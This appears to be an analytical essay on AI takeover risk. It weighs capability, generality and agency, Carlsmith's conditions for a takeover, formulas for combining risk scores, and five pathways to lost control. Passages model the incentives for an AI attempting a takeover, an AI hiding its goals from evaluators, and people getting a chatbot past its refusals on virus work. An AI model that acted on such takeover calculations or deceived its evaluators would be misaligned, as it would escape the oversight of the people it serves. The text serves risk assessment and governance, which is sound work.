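One candidate is judgement when feedback is slow or ambiguous. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) tested some work of this kind. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

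A takeover would probably require a lot of judgement, because nobody can rehearse it and it is hard to predict how governments would respond. But a system might need less judgement if it were fast, cheap to run and able to make many small attempts, or if a capable person were advising it. A lack of good judgement probably rules out some plans today, but there is no evidence that it rules out all of them.

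### Agency and the scales for measuring it

Several scales for agency measure different parts of it. Mitchell and colleagues rank a system by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), rank it by the role left to the user. From the lowest of their five levels to the highest, the user operates the system, collaborates with it, advises it, approves its actions, or only observes it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, separately rates a system's autonomy, how much it can affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals, and its generality.

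Agency seems to increase in steps because the scale divides it into five labelled levels. The levels rank systems but don't measure how much they differ in risk. The change from approving actions to observing them might matter more than all the earlier changes together.

The arithmetic of long plans suggests that a small increase in autonomy could have a large effect on whether a user stops a harmful plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan includes eight actions that a careful person would stop. A user who has to approve every action, and who spots each harmful one half the time, would miss all eight in only 0.4% of cases. A user who observes, and checks one action in ten with the same care, has a 5% chance of catching each harmful action and would miss all eight in 66% of cases. Many users would fall between these two, checking a fifth or half of the actions, so autonomy in this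 example is a dial. The calculation assumes that each check is independent, but a user who has come to trust the system may approve all eight actions without reading them.

Goal-directedness is harder to measure than autonomy, partly because people use the word to mean different things. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that arguments for AI risk switch between these meanings. Companies have an economic reason to build systems that pursue goals in some sense, but that doesn't mean the systems will pursue goals in the sense that leads to a drive to control everything.

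That drive fits what Grace calls utility maximisation, which means always choosing the action that best promotes a fixed set of preferences. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the computation is intractable. Real systems lie along something like a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, and a thermostat that also opens windows is further along. A system that would upgrade the house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is much further along. Grace suspects that this spectrum is too simple, since a system could make consistent choices without any tendency to make itself more consistent.

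She also describes a household robot made from a huge number of "if this, then that" rules. It could tidy a house reliably, and an observer might say it wanted the house tidy, but it would have no reason to look for new ways to achieve this. In principle, locking the cupboard where the robot keeps the broom would distinguish it from a robot that plans toward a goal. The rule-based robot would probably stop or repeat itself, while the planning robot would look for the key or another broom. A useful measure of goal-directedness would therefore record how far a system goes to get around obstacles, as well as how often it finishes the job.

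Grace's picture of the economy is partly out of date. She imagined demand mostly for systems that transform an input in some known way without trying to bring about an outcome, and agents now do much more than that. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its own agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But this progress doesn't refute her objection, because an agent can finish a four-hour task without having any aims beyond it. Grace points out that if a perfect maximiser would cause a disaster and a rock wouldn't, some amount of goal-directedness must be enough to cause one, but nobody has found out how much.

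### Prerequisites and incentives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks goal-directedness into parts that are easier to examine. He identifies three groups of conditions that would have to hold for an AI to deliberately choose a takeover as a rational plan with a realistic chance of success.

Some of the conditions concern the system's abilities as an agent. It must be able to make and evaluate plans, its search for plans must be wide enough to include takeover, its behaviour must follow from its plans, and it must be coherent enough to carry them out. People often fail the last two conditions, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then stay at home.

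Other conditions concern the system's goals. The goals must include causing some outcome in the world, because power is useful for causing outcomes. They must also extend far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to be useful. A system whose only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. This time horizon is how far ahead a system's goals reach, while METR's is how long a task the system can do. A model could complete tasks that take people days without having any goals that extend beyond the end of each task.

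For any takeover plan, these conditions work as gates. A system whose goals end in five minutes won't choose a plan that takes a year, however good it is at planning. But most of the conditions come in degrees, and the level required depends on the plan. If a more capable system could take over in a week, goals that extend for a month would be long enough, even if they were too short for a slower system.

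The remaining conditions concern incentives, and these are dials. They include how much the system would gain from a successful takeover, how well it could do without one, how likely it thinks success is, how bad it considers failure, and how averse it is to the actions required, such as lying or killing.

To see how they interact, suppose the system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and its best peaceful alternative at 60. If it maximises expected value, it will attempt a takeover only when it thinks the chance of success is above 60%. The table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

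| Change to the system's values | Chance of success needed before it tries |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Peaceful alternative worth 90 | 90% |
| Aversion to the means costs it 20 | 80% |
| Failure worth −100 | 80% |

The chance of success a system requires before attempting a takeover changes smoothly with its incentives, but each system's decision is abrupt. A system that requires a 60% chance cooperates at 59% and attempts a takeover at 61%. An observer could therefore see no misbehaviour for a long time while the system was becoming more willing to misbehave. Systems with different values would switch at different points, so across many systems the share attempting a takeover would rise gradually.

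Carlsmith's main criticism of older arguments for AI risk is that they assume a system so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system is above every threshold in the table, so its incentives hardly matter. When a takeover's success is doubtful, a modest aversion to lying or a better peaceful alternative could decide whether the system attempts it. He doesn't claim that real systems will calculate expected values precisely, and he notes that some may at first seek only a little more freedom or a few more resources, without aiming at takeover.

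His list partly answers Grace, because someone can test planning, coherence and the reach of a system's goals separately, but it doesn't supply the missing numbers. A claim that a design lacks agency is therefore most useful when it is specific, such as that the system has no preferences about anything after the current task. The vaguer claim that it "isn't very agentic" could describe a system that lacks one of Carlsmith's prerequisites, or one that meets them all but currently has only weak incentives.

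### Gates that move

An *absolute gate* would stay closed whatever else changed. A system with no effect on anything, even the people who read its output, would be behind such a gate, but it would also be useless. Whether a *practical gate* stays closed depends on circumstances such as the strength of defences, the money available and people's willingness to help. Nearly all the gates in this section are practical.

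Defenders can move a practical gate without changing the AI. In the chain of 32 steps, a system needs a reliability of 97.9% per step to have an even chance of finishing. If defenders add a separate 1% chance of catching and stopping it at each step, it needs 98.8%. If they raise that chance to 5%, even a system that never makes a mistake will finish only 19% of the time. To do better, it would have to find a shorter plan or become harder to detect. These detection rates are invented. AISI's published results don't provide real ones because its simulated networks had no active defenders, though AISI plans to add them.

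Changes in a system's surroundings can also make the gate easier to pass. A company that gives an agent administrator access removes several steps from any attack the agent might attempt. Cheaper computation would let a model try each step more often, and a freelance market that accepts anonymous clients would help it hire people with skills it lacks. A finding that a system is too weak, too narrow or too passive to succeed therefore depends on both the system and its surroundings, and a change in either is a reason to test it again.

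## Choosing a formula for combining the three

After scoring a system on capability, generality and agency, an assessor still needs a formula to combine the scores into one judgement about risk. The choice of formula matters a great deal for the systems people argue about, which are strong in one or two properties and weak in the rest, but makes little difference for systems that are strong or weak in all three.

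Four invented systems can serve as test cases. Each has a score from 0 to 1 for each property.

| System | Capability | Generality | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Passive generalist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weak general agent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Full agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The narrow expert might be a program that designs proteins and runs its own follow-up searches. The passive generalist is a very capable language model that only answers questions. The weak general agent is a small language model that runs in a loop with a browser and an email account. The full agent is strong in all three properties.

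### Six candidates

Six simple formulas cover all four combinations of shape and zero point.

| | No risk when a property is absent | Some risk when a property is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Step | All-or-nothing AND | Count of strong properties |
| Slope | Product; minimum | Weighted sum; product plus a constant |

The next table applies the formulas to the four systems. The AND and the count use a cut-off of 0.5, the sum uses equal weights, and the constant is 0.05. These values are illustrative. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the formulas use different units.

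| Formula | Narrow expert | Passive generalist | Weak general agent | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.081 | 0.216 | 0.729 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Product plus a constant | 0.068 | 0.131 | 0.266 | 0.779 |

The AND formula assigns full risk to a system that reaches the cut-off on all three properties and no risk to any other system. It fits a single plan with known requirements that only the system can supply. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the weak general agent from no risk to full risk, although the system is the same.

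Multiplying the three properties means that each one scales the effect of the other two. This fits a risk that requires several steps, such as a system attempting a takeover, being able to carry it out, and overcoming the people who resist. If each number is the probability of one step given that the earlier ones have happened, multiplying them is correct. But scores for capability and agency aren't such probabilities, and multiplying scores works only if each is proportional to one.

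The minimum depends only on the weakest property. A baker with flour for ten loaves and yeast for two can bake two loaves, and more flour won't help. The minimum and the product are both zero when a property is absent, but when all three are present, improving a property other than the weakest raises only the product. If a developer doubles the passive generalist's capability from 0.45 to 0.9, its product doubles from about 0.04 to 0.08, while its minimum stays at 0.1. A company that wants to scale up a passive model without adding safeguards is therefore assuming that risk follows something like the minimum. It would have to show that extra capability can't make up for a shortage of agency.

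The count needs only a yes or no for each property, which is convenient for officials who have to sort many systems quickly. But it gives the passive generalist and the weak general agent the same score, and it doesn't distinguish a system that barely reaches the cut-off from one that far exceeds it.

In a weighted sum, strength in one property makes up for weakness in another. Even with no agency, the passive generalist would score 0.6, two-thirds of the full agent's score. This method seems wrong for takeover by a single machine, but it could be reasonable for a total of many harms that require different properties, such as the leaked data, lost jobs and deaths that Mitchell and colleagues consider.

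The weights can also decide which system scores higher. If capability counts for half and the other two properties for a quarter each, the passive generalist scores 0.70 and the weak general agent 0.58, which reverses their order. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes an example at FEMA, the US disaster agency. For most of its grant programmes, FEMA based 20 per cent of the risk score on the threat of attack and 80 per cent on the consequences. The consequences depended mostly on population, so the formula came close to ranking places by population alone. The reviewers thought FEMA had chosen the weights ad hoc and recommended that outside experts check them.

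Adding a constant to the product allows for risk that needs none of the three properties. The constant matters most for the systems that look safest. Here it nearly quadruples the narrow expert's score but raises the full agent's by only 7 per cent. But the constant is the same for every system, so it can't reflect that a passive generalist advising a government has more ways to contribute to a loss of control than a pocket calculator has.

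### The problem of scale

Suppose two laboratories test the same four systems. One reports capability as above, and the other reports the square of that number, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. Both scales run from 0 to 1 and rank the systems' capability in the same order, and nothing about capability gives a reason to prefer one scale. But under four of the six formulas, changing the scale reverses whether the passive generalist or the weak general agent has the higher risk score.

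| Formula | Passive generalist, original scale | Weak general agent, original scale | Passive generalist, capability squared | Weak general agent, capability squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 | 0.073 | 0.065 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Weighted sum | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.603 | 0.597 |
| Product plus a constant | 0.131 | 0.266 | 0.123 | 0.115 |

If the second laboratory raises capability to the power *k* instead of squaring it, the weak general agent's product is 8 × (1/3)*ᵏ* times the passive generalist's, so the order reverses for any *k* above about 1.9. The AND and the count don't change as long as the laboratory raises the capability cut-off to the same power, because they depend only on which side of its cut-off each score falls.

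Multiplication makes sense only on a scale with a true zero and meaningful ratios. Length is such a scale, since a length of zero is no length at all and 20 metres is twice 10 metres. Temperature in Celsius is not, because zero is only the point where water freezes and 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

None of the three properties has a scale of the right kind. METR's time horizons come closest, because one task can take twice as long as another. But nobody has shown that doubling a model's time horizon doubles what the model could contribute to a takeover. Generality depends on the level of performance that the evaluator asks for, and the published levels of autonomy are only ranks.

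Verbal ratings have the same problem. The blog post *Low = 1, Medium = 2, High = 97.1* (2015) criticises analysts who rate threats, vulnerabilities and impacts as low, medium or high, replace the words with 1, 2 and 3, and multiply. By that method, a system with three medium ratings scores 8, and one with two high ratings and a low one scores 9. With 1, 3 and 4 instead, the first system would score 27 and the second 16.

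Multiplying the scores can also unintentionally square capability. Bengio and colleagues list intelligence among the things that agency depends on. If the agency and capability scores both reflect how well a system plans, multiplying them counts that skill twice.

### Factors that depend on one another

Counterterrorism analysts have argued for years over a similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula can misdirect spending on defence. It ignores correlations among the three factors, and the risks it gives for separate targets can't simply be added together. The numbers assigned to the factors are subjective and ambiguous, and the resulting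 risk scores don't show how best to divide a limited budget.

Correlation causes the same trouble with AI systems. In an invented example, Company A runs two systems, one scoring 0.9 for both capability and agency and the other scoring 0.1 for both. Company B runs two systems that score 0.6 for both, and all four systems are equally general. A's average scores are 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, while B's multiply to 0.36, so B looks more dangerous. But multiplying each system's scores before averaging gives A 0.41 and B still 0.36. Averaging first obscures the one system that is both capable and agentic. Real companies may well resemble A, because they have the most to gain from giving autonomy to their most capable systems.

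The National Research Council accepted the formula for natural hazards. Engineers assessing flood risk estimate how often a river reaches a given level, how likely the levees are to fail at that level, and how much damage the water would do. They have long records and can compare their predictions with real floods. The Council judged the formula inadequate for terrorism because the factors aren't independent and a choice that affects one factor influences the others. Analysts can handle the dependence by multiplying conditional probabilities, but they need a different kind of model for the feedback.

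Even floods involve some feedback. Better levees encourage people to build on the flood plain, which raises the losses when a levee fails. A safer AI design could similarly raise the losses from a failure if it led governments to depend on it more heavily.

Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in 2010. They called expected losses "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk and saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorists and for natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with an example. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both.

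Plan B is the better bet for the attacker, so under the usual analysis, the best choice is to defend only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. If there is a 60 per cent chance that B would work, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while the divided defence saves 576,000. The usual analysis used accurate probabilities but left out what the attacker could learn before acting.

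Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. The attack's probability of success then depends on the attacker's patience, which doesn't appear in the formula. A goal-directed AI could wait too, so a small gain in capability might make it act. An evaluator who scored its willingness to act separately from its ability would miss this. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI less powerful than humans would have reason to hide its goals, so a low agency score deserves less trust if the system is capable enough to deceive its evaluators.

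Ezell replied that toy examples didn't prove that other methods would work at the scale of real terrorism analysis, and he cited the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They added that nobody had shown that the formula did better than random choice.

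They are right about the logic, but their counterexamples show only that the formula can misrank risks, not how often it does. Switching to a minimum or a weighted sum wouldn't remove the problem either. Cox (2009) made similar criticisms of any scoring system that leaves out interdependencies and attackers' responses. He prefers a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each option before choosing a defence.

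How strongly this criticism applies to AI depends on the system. A protein-structure program doesn't change its behaviour in response to a risk assessment, so it is closer to the flood, although its users may adapt. A capable agent is closer to the terrorist if it knows how people test it.

### Almost necessary

An evaluator who gives a system an agency score of 0 usually means that the tests found no agency, not that the system has none. The difference can matter when the three scores are multiplied. If the passive generalist's agency is really 0.04 and the evaluator rounds it to 0, the product falls from 0.03 to 0.

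Bayesian networks can represent a property as almost necessary. They are diagrams of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of its probability for every combination of causes. A table for three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, while one for the 10 to 15 causes common in practice needs between 1,024 and 32,768 (Drużdżel, *“Canonical” Models*). *Canonical probabilistic models for knowledge engineering* (Díez and Druzdzel, 2006) reviews standard patterns that require far fewer numbers.

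One such pattern is the *noisy-AND*. An ordinary AND gives no chance of the effect when any condition is missing. In a noisy-AND, something else may stand in for the missing condition, with a small probability. For three properties, the probability of takeover is

*P* = *q* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃,

where *q* is the probability when all three properties are present. Each *s* is 1 if the system has that property and otherwise the chance that something else supplies it.

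The *noisy-OR* is for causes that can each produce the effect alone. Suppose burning toast sets off a smoke alarm 60 per cent of the time and a candle sets it off 20 per cent of the time. With both in the room, the alarm stays silent only if neither triggers it. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, so the alarm sounds 68 per cent of the time.

In a plain noisy-OR, the alarm has no chance of sounding when there is no toast and no candle. The lecture slides *Building Decision Models* call this assumption "not very realistic" and add a *leak*, an extra cause that is always present and represents everything the modeller has left out. For the alarm, the leak might include a faulty battery and steam from a shower.

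We can combine the two patterns by treating the noisy-AND as one cause of takeover and the leak as another. The table uses invented numbers, in which a system with all three properties has a 10 per cent chance of takeover and the leak is 0.1 per cent. The chance that something else supplies a missing property is 2 per cent for capability, 10 per cent for generality and 20 per cent for agency. A property counts as present if its score is at least 0.5.

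| Formula | Narrow expert | Passive generalist | Weak general agent | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Noisy-AND | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Noisy-AND with leak | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 10.1% |

The passive generalist now has a higher risk than the weak general agent, because under these numbers agency is easier to get from outside the model than capability. A person can supply some agency by giving the model a goal and carrying out its advice, but few people could supply superhuman skill. Someone who disagrees can challenge the 20 per cent or the 2 per cent. Both figures are claims about what people and other systems might do, so evidence bears on them more directly than on the choice between capability and its square.

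*Building Decision Models* also warns that there are two ways to ask experts for the numbers in a leaky noisy-OR. An expert who estimates the overall risk of takeover with a passive generalist should answer 2.1 per cent, which already includes the leak. One who estimates only the risk through the noisy-AND should answer 2 per cent. Adding the leak to the first answer would count it twice.

The noisy-AND still assumes that the substitutes are independent. The narrow expert lacks both generality and agency, and its risk of 0.2 per cent comes from multiplying the chances that something else supplies each one. If anyone who provided the missing skills would also provide the persistence, the risk would be 1 per cent. The substitutes could easily be linked in this way in a takeover attempt with human help, because an ally who joins one part of the plan may be willing to help with the rest.

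### Probability and severity

One property can affect both the probability of an outcome and its severity. Bengio and colleagues argue that capability raises the probability of losing control, because a system needs skills such as hacking and deception to free itself. They say it also raises the severity, because skills such as designing bioweapons or controlling robots would let a rogue system do more damage.

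Suppose, for illustration, that the product of the three scores is the probability of losing control of a system, and that severity is proportional to capability. The risk is then 0.065 for the weak general agent and 0.073 for the passive generalist, the same as on the squared scale, because capability is counted twice. The weak general agent is more likely to get out of control, so a team that wants to prevent escapes should focus on it. The passive generalist has the higher expected harm, so a team that wants to limit expected damage should give it slightly more attention.

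Severity may also need a formula with a ceiling. Extra capability can hardly make a completed takeover worse, so it matters mainly by making a takeover more likely. If people regain control within a week, the damage could range from a few deleted files to an epidemic, and a more capable system could do much more damage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that its effects are permanent. Multiplying the two gives the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe. Permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence, need a separate term.

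A safeguard can reduce the risk of permanent loss even if a larger share of the remaining catastrophes are permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and that a fifth of catastrophes are permanent, so the risk of permanent loss is 2 per cent. A safeguard that mostly prevents recoverable catastrophes might cut the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent, with three-eighths of them permanent. The permanent share would nearly double, but the risk of permanent loss would fall to 1.5 per cent.

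### A function for each pathway

In their preprint, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki reject using a single product of factors for all existential risk from AI. For each pathway, they want a specific reason to believe that one missing factor would eliminate the risk. Persistence isn't always necessary, because a single action can have lasting effects even if the system stops running afterwards. Cutting off a system's tools doesn't prevent every harm, because people can act on its output.

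They propose a separate function for each of four pathways, with different inputs.

| Pathway | Inputs to its function |
|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | Capability, autonomy, external access, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment, weakness of safeguards |
| Human misuse | Capability, external access, severity of misuse, weakness of safeguards |
| Organisational failure | Capability, external access, organisational vulnerability, weakness of safeguards |
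| Competitive deployment | Capability, external access, competitive pressure, weakness of safeguards |

Autonomy is an input only to the first function, and generality isn't a separate input to any of them. In this model, a design that limits autonomy directly reduces the risk from autonomous misalignment, but someone would have to show separately that it reduces the other three risks. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that leaving a factor out of a function doesn't prove it irrelevant.

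To illustrate a pathway with a steep rise, they use an S-shaped curve in which pairs of factors can reinforce each other. A version for capability (*c*), generality (*g*) and agency (*a*), with invented coefficients, is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), where *u* = −6 + (*c* + *g* + *a*) + 3(*cg* + *ca* + *ga*).

The narrow expert scores 0.02, the passive generalist 0.24, the weak general agent 0.42 and the full agent 0.98. If a developer removes all of the passive generalist's remaining agency, its score falls only to 0.15. The curve rises steeply enough to look like a gate, but it never reaches zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that anyone who thinks an outcome is impossible under certain conditions has to justify that restriction and add it explicitly.

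This approach avoids the main fault of a universal product, but it needs much more information. With all seven inputs for autonomous misalignment, the curve would have 29 coefficients: one for the starting level, one for each input and one for each pair of inputs. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of them or specify how to combine the four pathways. Their framework is a good checklist of what to investigate, but it can't yet be used to rank two systems.

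### The case for simple formulas

A simple formula makes disagreements easier to find. Anyone can recalculate the product of three scores by hand and see which score produced the result. This is much harder with a formula that has 29 coefficients.

Complicated methods can also make weak data look precise. The National Research Council describes one that combined experts' ratings of fences, gates, guards and other protections into an index for a whole area. In a hypothetical test on downtown Chicago, improved security raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the analysts reported as a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability. The reviewers noted that if the figures were accurate only to within 20 per cent, the true values could be 63 before the improvements and 55 after, which would reverse the finding.

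The product is just as vulnerable to errors of that size. If each score could be off by 20 per cent but none can exceed 1, the passive generalist's product could be as high as 0.12 and the weak general agent's as low as 0.11. Even if everyone agreed on the formula and the scales, we couldn't tell from the scores which system was riskier.

There is some evidence that simple patterns can approximate complicated relationships. Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011) cite a study of three real Bayesian networks whose builders had filled in every table without assuming a simple pattern. The noisy-OR and its extension to graded effects, the noisy-MAX, fitted up to half of the tables well. When the researchers replaced some of the tables with these patterns, the answers to their queries were still good approximations. A noisy gate is therefore a reasonable first guess for takeover, but there is no full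 table to compare it with.

A formula only has to be good enough for the decision that depends on it. Brown and Cox observe that information has no value if it can't change a decision, and the same is true of a more elaborate formula. An evaluator can therefore try several formulas, on more than one reasonable scale, to see whether the decision changes.

In the four-system example, the full agent scores at least as high as the others on every property. So it ranks first or ties for first under any formula in which more of a property never lowers the risk, whatever the scale. A regulator who wants to reserve the strictest controls for the full agent doesn't need to choose among the formulas.

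It is harder to decide whether the passive generalist needs tighter controls than the weak general agent, because the answer depends on the formula, the weights and the scale. The regulator would learn more by investigating how easily each system could get what it lacks from its users or from other AI systems.

Exempting the passive generalist altogether would require the most evidence. Its agency is 0.1 rather than 0, so of the six simple formulas, only the AND gives it a score of zero. A developer who wants the exemption would have to show that agency has a cut-off, that the system is safely below it, and that nobody else could supply the missing agency.

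## Testing whether risk falls to zero when one property is missing

Finding out whether a missing property brings the risk to zero requires examining the ways the outcome could actually happen. A formula can't settle the question because choosing one already assumes an answer, since a product gives zero when a property is missing and a noisy-AND doesn't.

To run the test, an analyst lists the pathways to the chosen outcome and marks which properties each one needs from the AI. The analyst then sets one property to zero, strikes out every pathway that needs it, and adds up the probabilities of the pathways that are left.

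Suppose, with invented numbers, that people could permanently lose control in two independent ways. There is a 5% chance that an AI system seeks control on its own initiative, and a 1% chance that a person directs a passive system towards the same end. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%. Without agency, only the second is possible, so the risk falls to 1%, a cut of 83%.

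If the assessor counts only takeovers that an AI initiates, the same change cuts the risk from 5% to zero, because a takeover by the person with the passive system no longer counts.

The assumption of independence hardly matters here. If every human-directed takeover happened in circumstances where an AI would also have taken over by itself, the total risk would be 5% and the reduction would be 80%. It matters much more whether the 1% would rise if people came to trust passive systems and used them more.

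### Five pathways

The tests that follow concern the risk that nearly everyone permanently loses the ability to change who or what governs them. This could happen through at least five pathways.

| Pathway | High capability | High generality | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system seizes control | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| People use AI to seize control | Needed | Depends on the plan | Not needed |
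| People hand over control gradually | Needed | Needed across all systems together | Authority to decide, but no goals of its own |
| Narrow agents collude | Needed in each agent's own field | Not needed in any one agent | Needed |
| Many weak copies act at once | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

If even one pathway on the list still works without the property, some risk remains. But the list is probably incomplete, so ruling out every pathway on it wouldn't prove that the risk is zero.

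### No agency

A very capable, general system that only answers questions has no preference about what happens after it answers, so it has no reason to hide its abilities, copy itself or resist a shutdown. If a plan runs into trouble, the system won't look for a way around it unless somebody asks. People would have to supply all the persistence, and they can lose their nerve, quarrel or end up in prison. These are very good reasons to think such a system won't start a takeover. The risk of that outcome is zero if the system truly has no agency and nobody gives it any.

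But people can supply the goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could exploit Scientist AI to design bioweapons, write propaganda or work out how to suppress political opposition. Today's chatbots refuse many such requests, partly because their developers have trained preferences into them. A system with no preferences has no preference against helping a dictator, so it needs another safeguard. Bengio and colleagues suggest that another instance of Scientist AI could estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm and block the answer if that likelihood exceeds a set limit. They stress that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

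Much of the evidence on how far a persistent person can get with a model's knowledge comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off, while the others had the internet but no AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

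So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results slightly favour AI. People who had it were more likely to succeed at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance), and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the fact estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models may therefore have helped novices a good deal or not at all, but they almost certainly didn't make them ten times as successful.

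The models may have helped so little because lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill of hand and eye that people get from practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. Better language models would change little if this were the only reason. However, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The models' limited capability was therefore part of the barrier in 2025, and that part is shrinking.

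The effect is larger for work done at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, concluded that neither its own Beam model nor a rival, Kimi K3, gave novices material help in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The sample was small, one result was an outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so this adds little to the randomised trial.

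None of these experiments tested an organisation with money and trained staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5 model comes closer. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In one exercise with a benign aim, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

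Six teams is a very small sample, and because all of them had the model, the exercise can't show what the specialists would have achieved without it. Anthropic was also judging its own product. It concluded that Mythos 5 doesn't yet replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 wasn't purely passive either, since participants in the biological tests generally had it search the web and use research tools. But people chose the goals, which is what matters for this pathway.

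Some people would supply such goals. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a story from The Guardian, describes five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026. Researchers had tried to use its Claude chatbot for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, and some got round the restrictions after it refused. One group wanted help with mutations that could let a bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases may not all have been attempts to make a weapon. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says in the same story that AI amplifies expertise but doesn't remove the need for it.

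Taking away the AI's agency leaves most of the weapons risk in place, at least where skilled people are involved. The evidence on loss of control is more indirect, because a group that releases a virus may kill many people without governing the survivors. The biological studies give a reason to keep the estimated risk from the human-directed pathway above zero, but they don't show how far above.

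### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. This scenario doesn't require a human conspirator either.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on their labour and spending. In the United States, labour has earned about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Wages shrink, so people have less power as consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to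 care what its citizens think. The companies that gain can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

Whether removing agency would prevent this depends on which part of agency is removed. No system in the scenario needs a goal beyond its ordinary job, so removing goal-directedness from every AI would leave the pathway largely intact. Removing autonomy would do more. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to give AI systems real authority over investment, hiring and suppliers, and a strict rule that AI may only advise would slow that down. The rule might not stop it, because a manager who approves a thousand recommendations a day would still leave most of the deciding to the AI.

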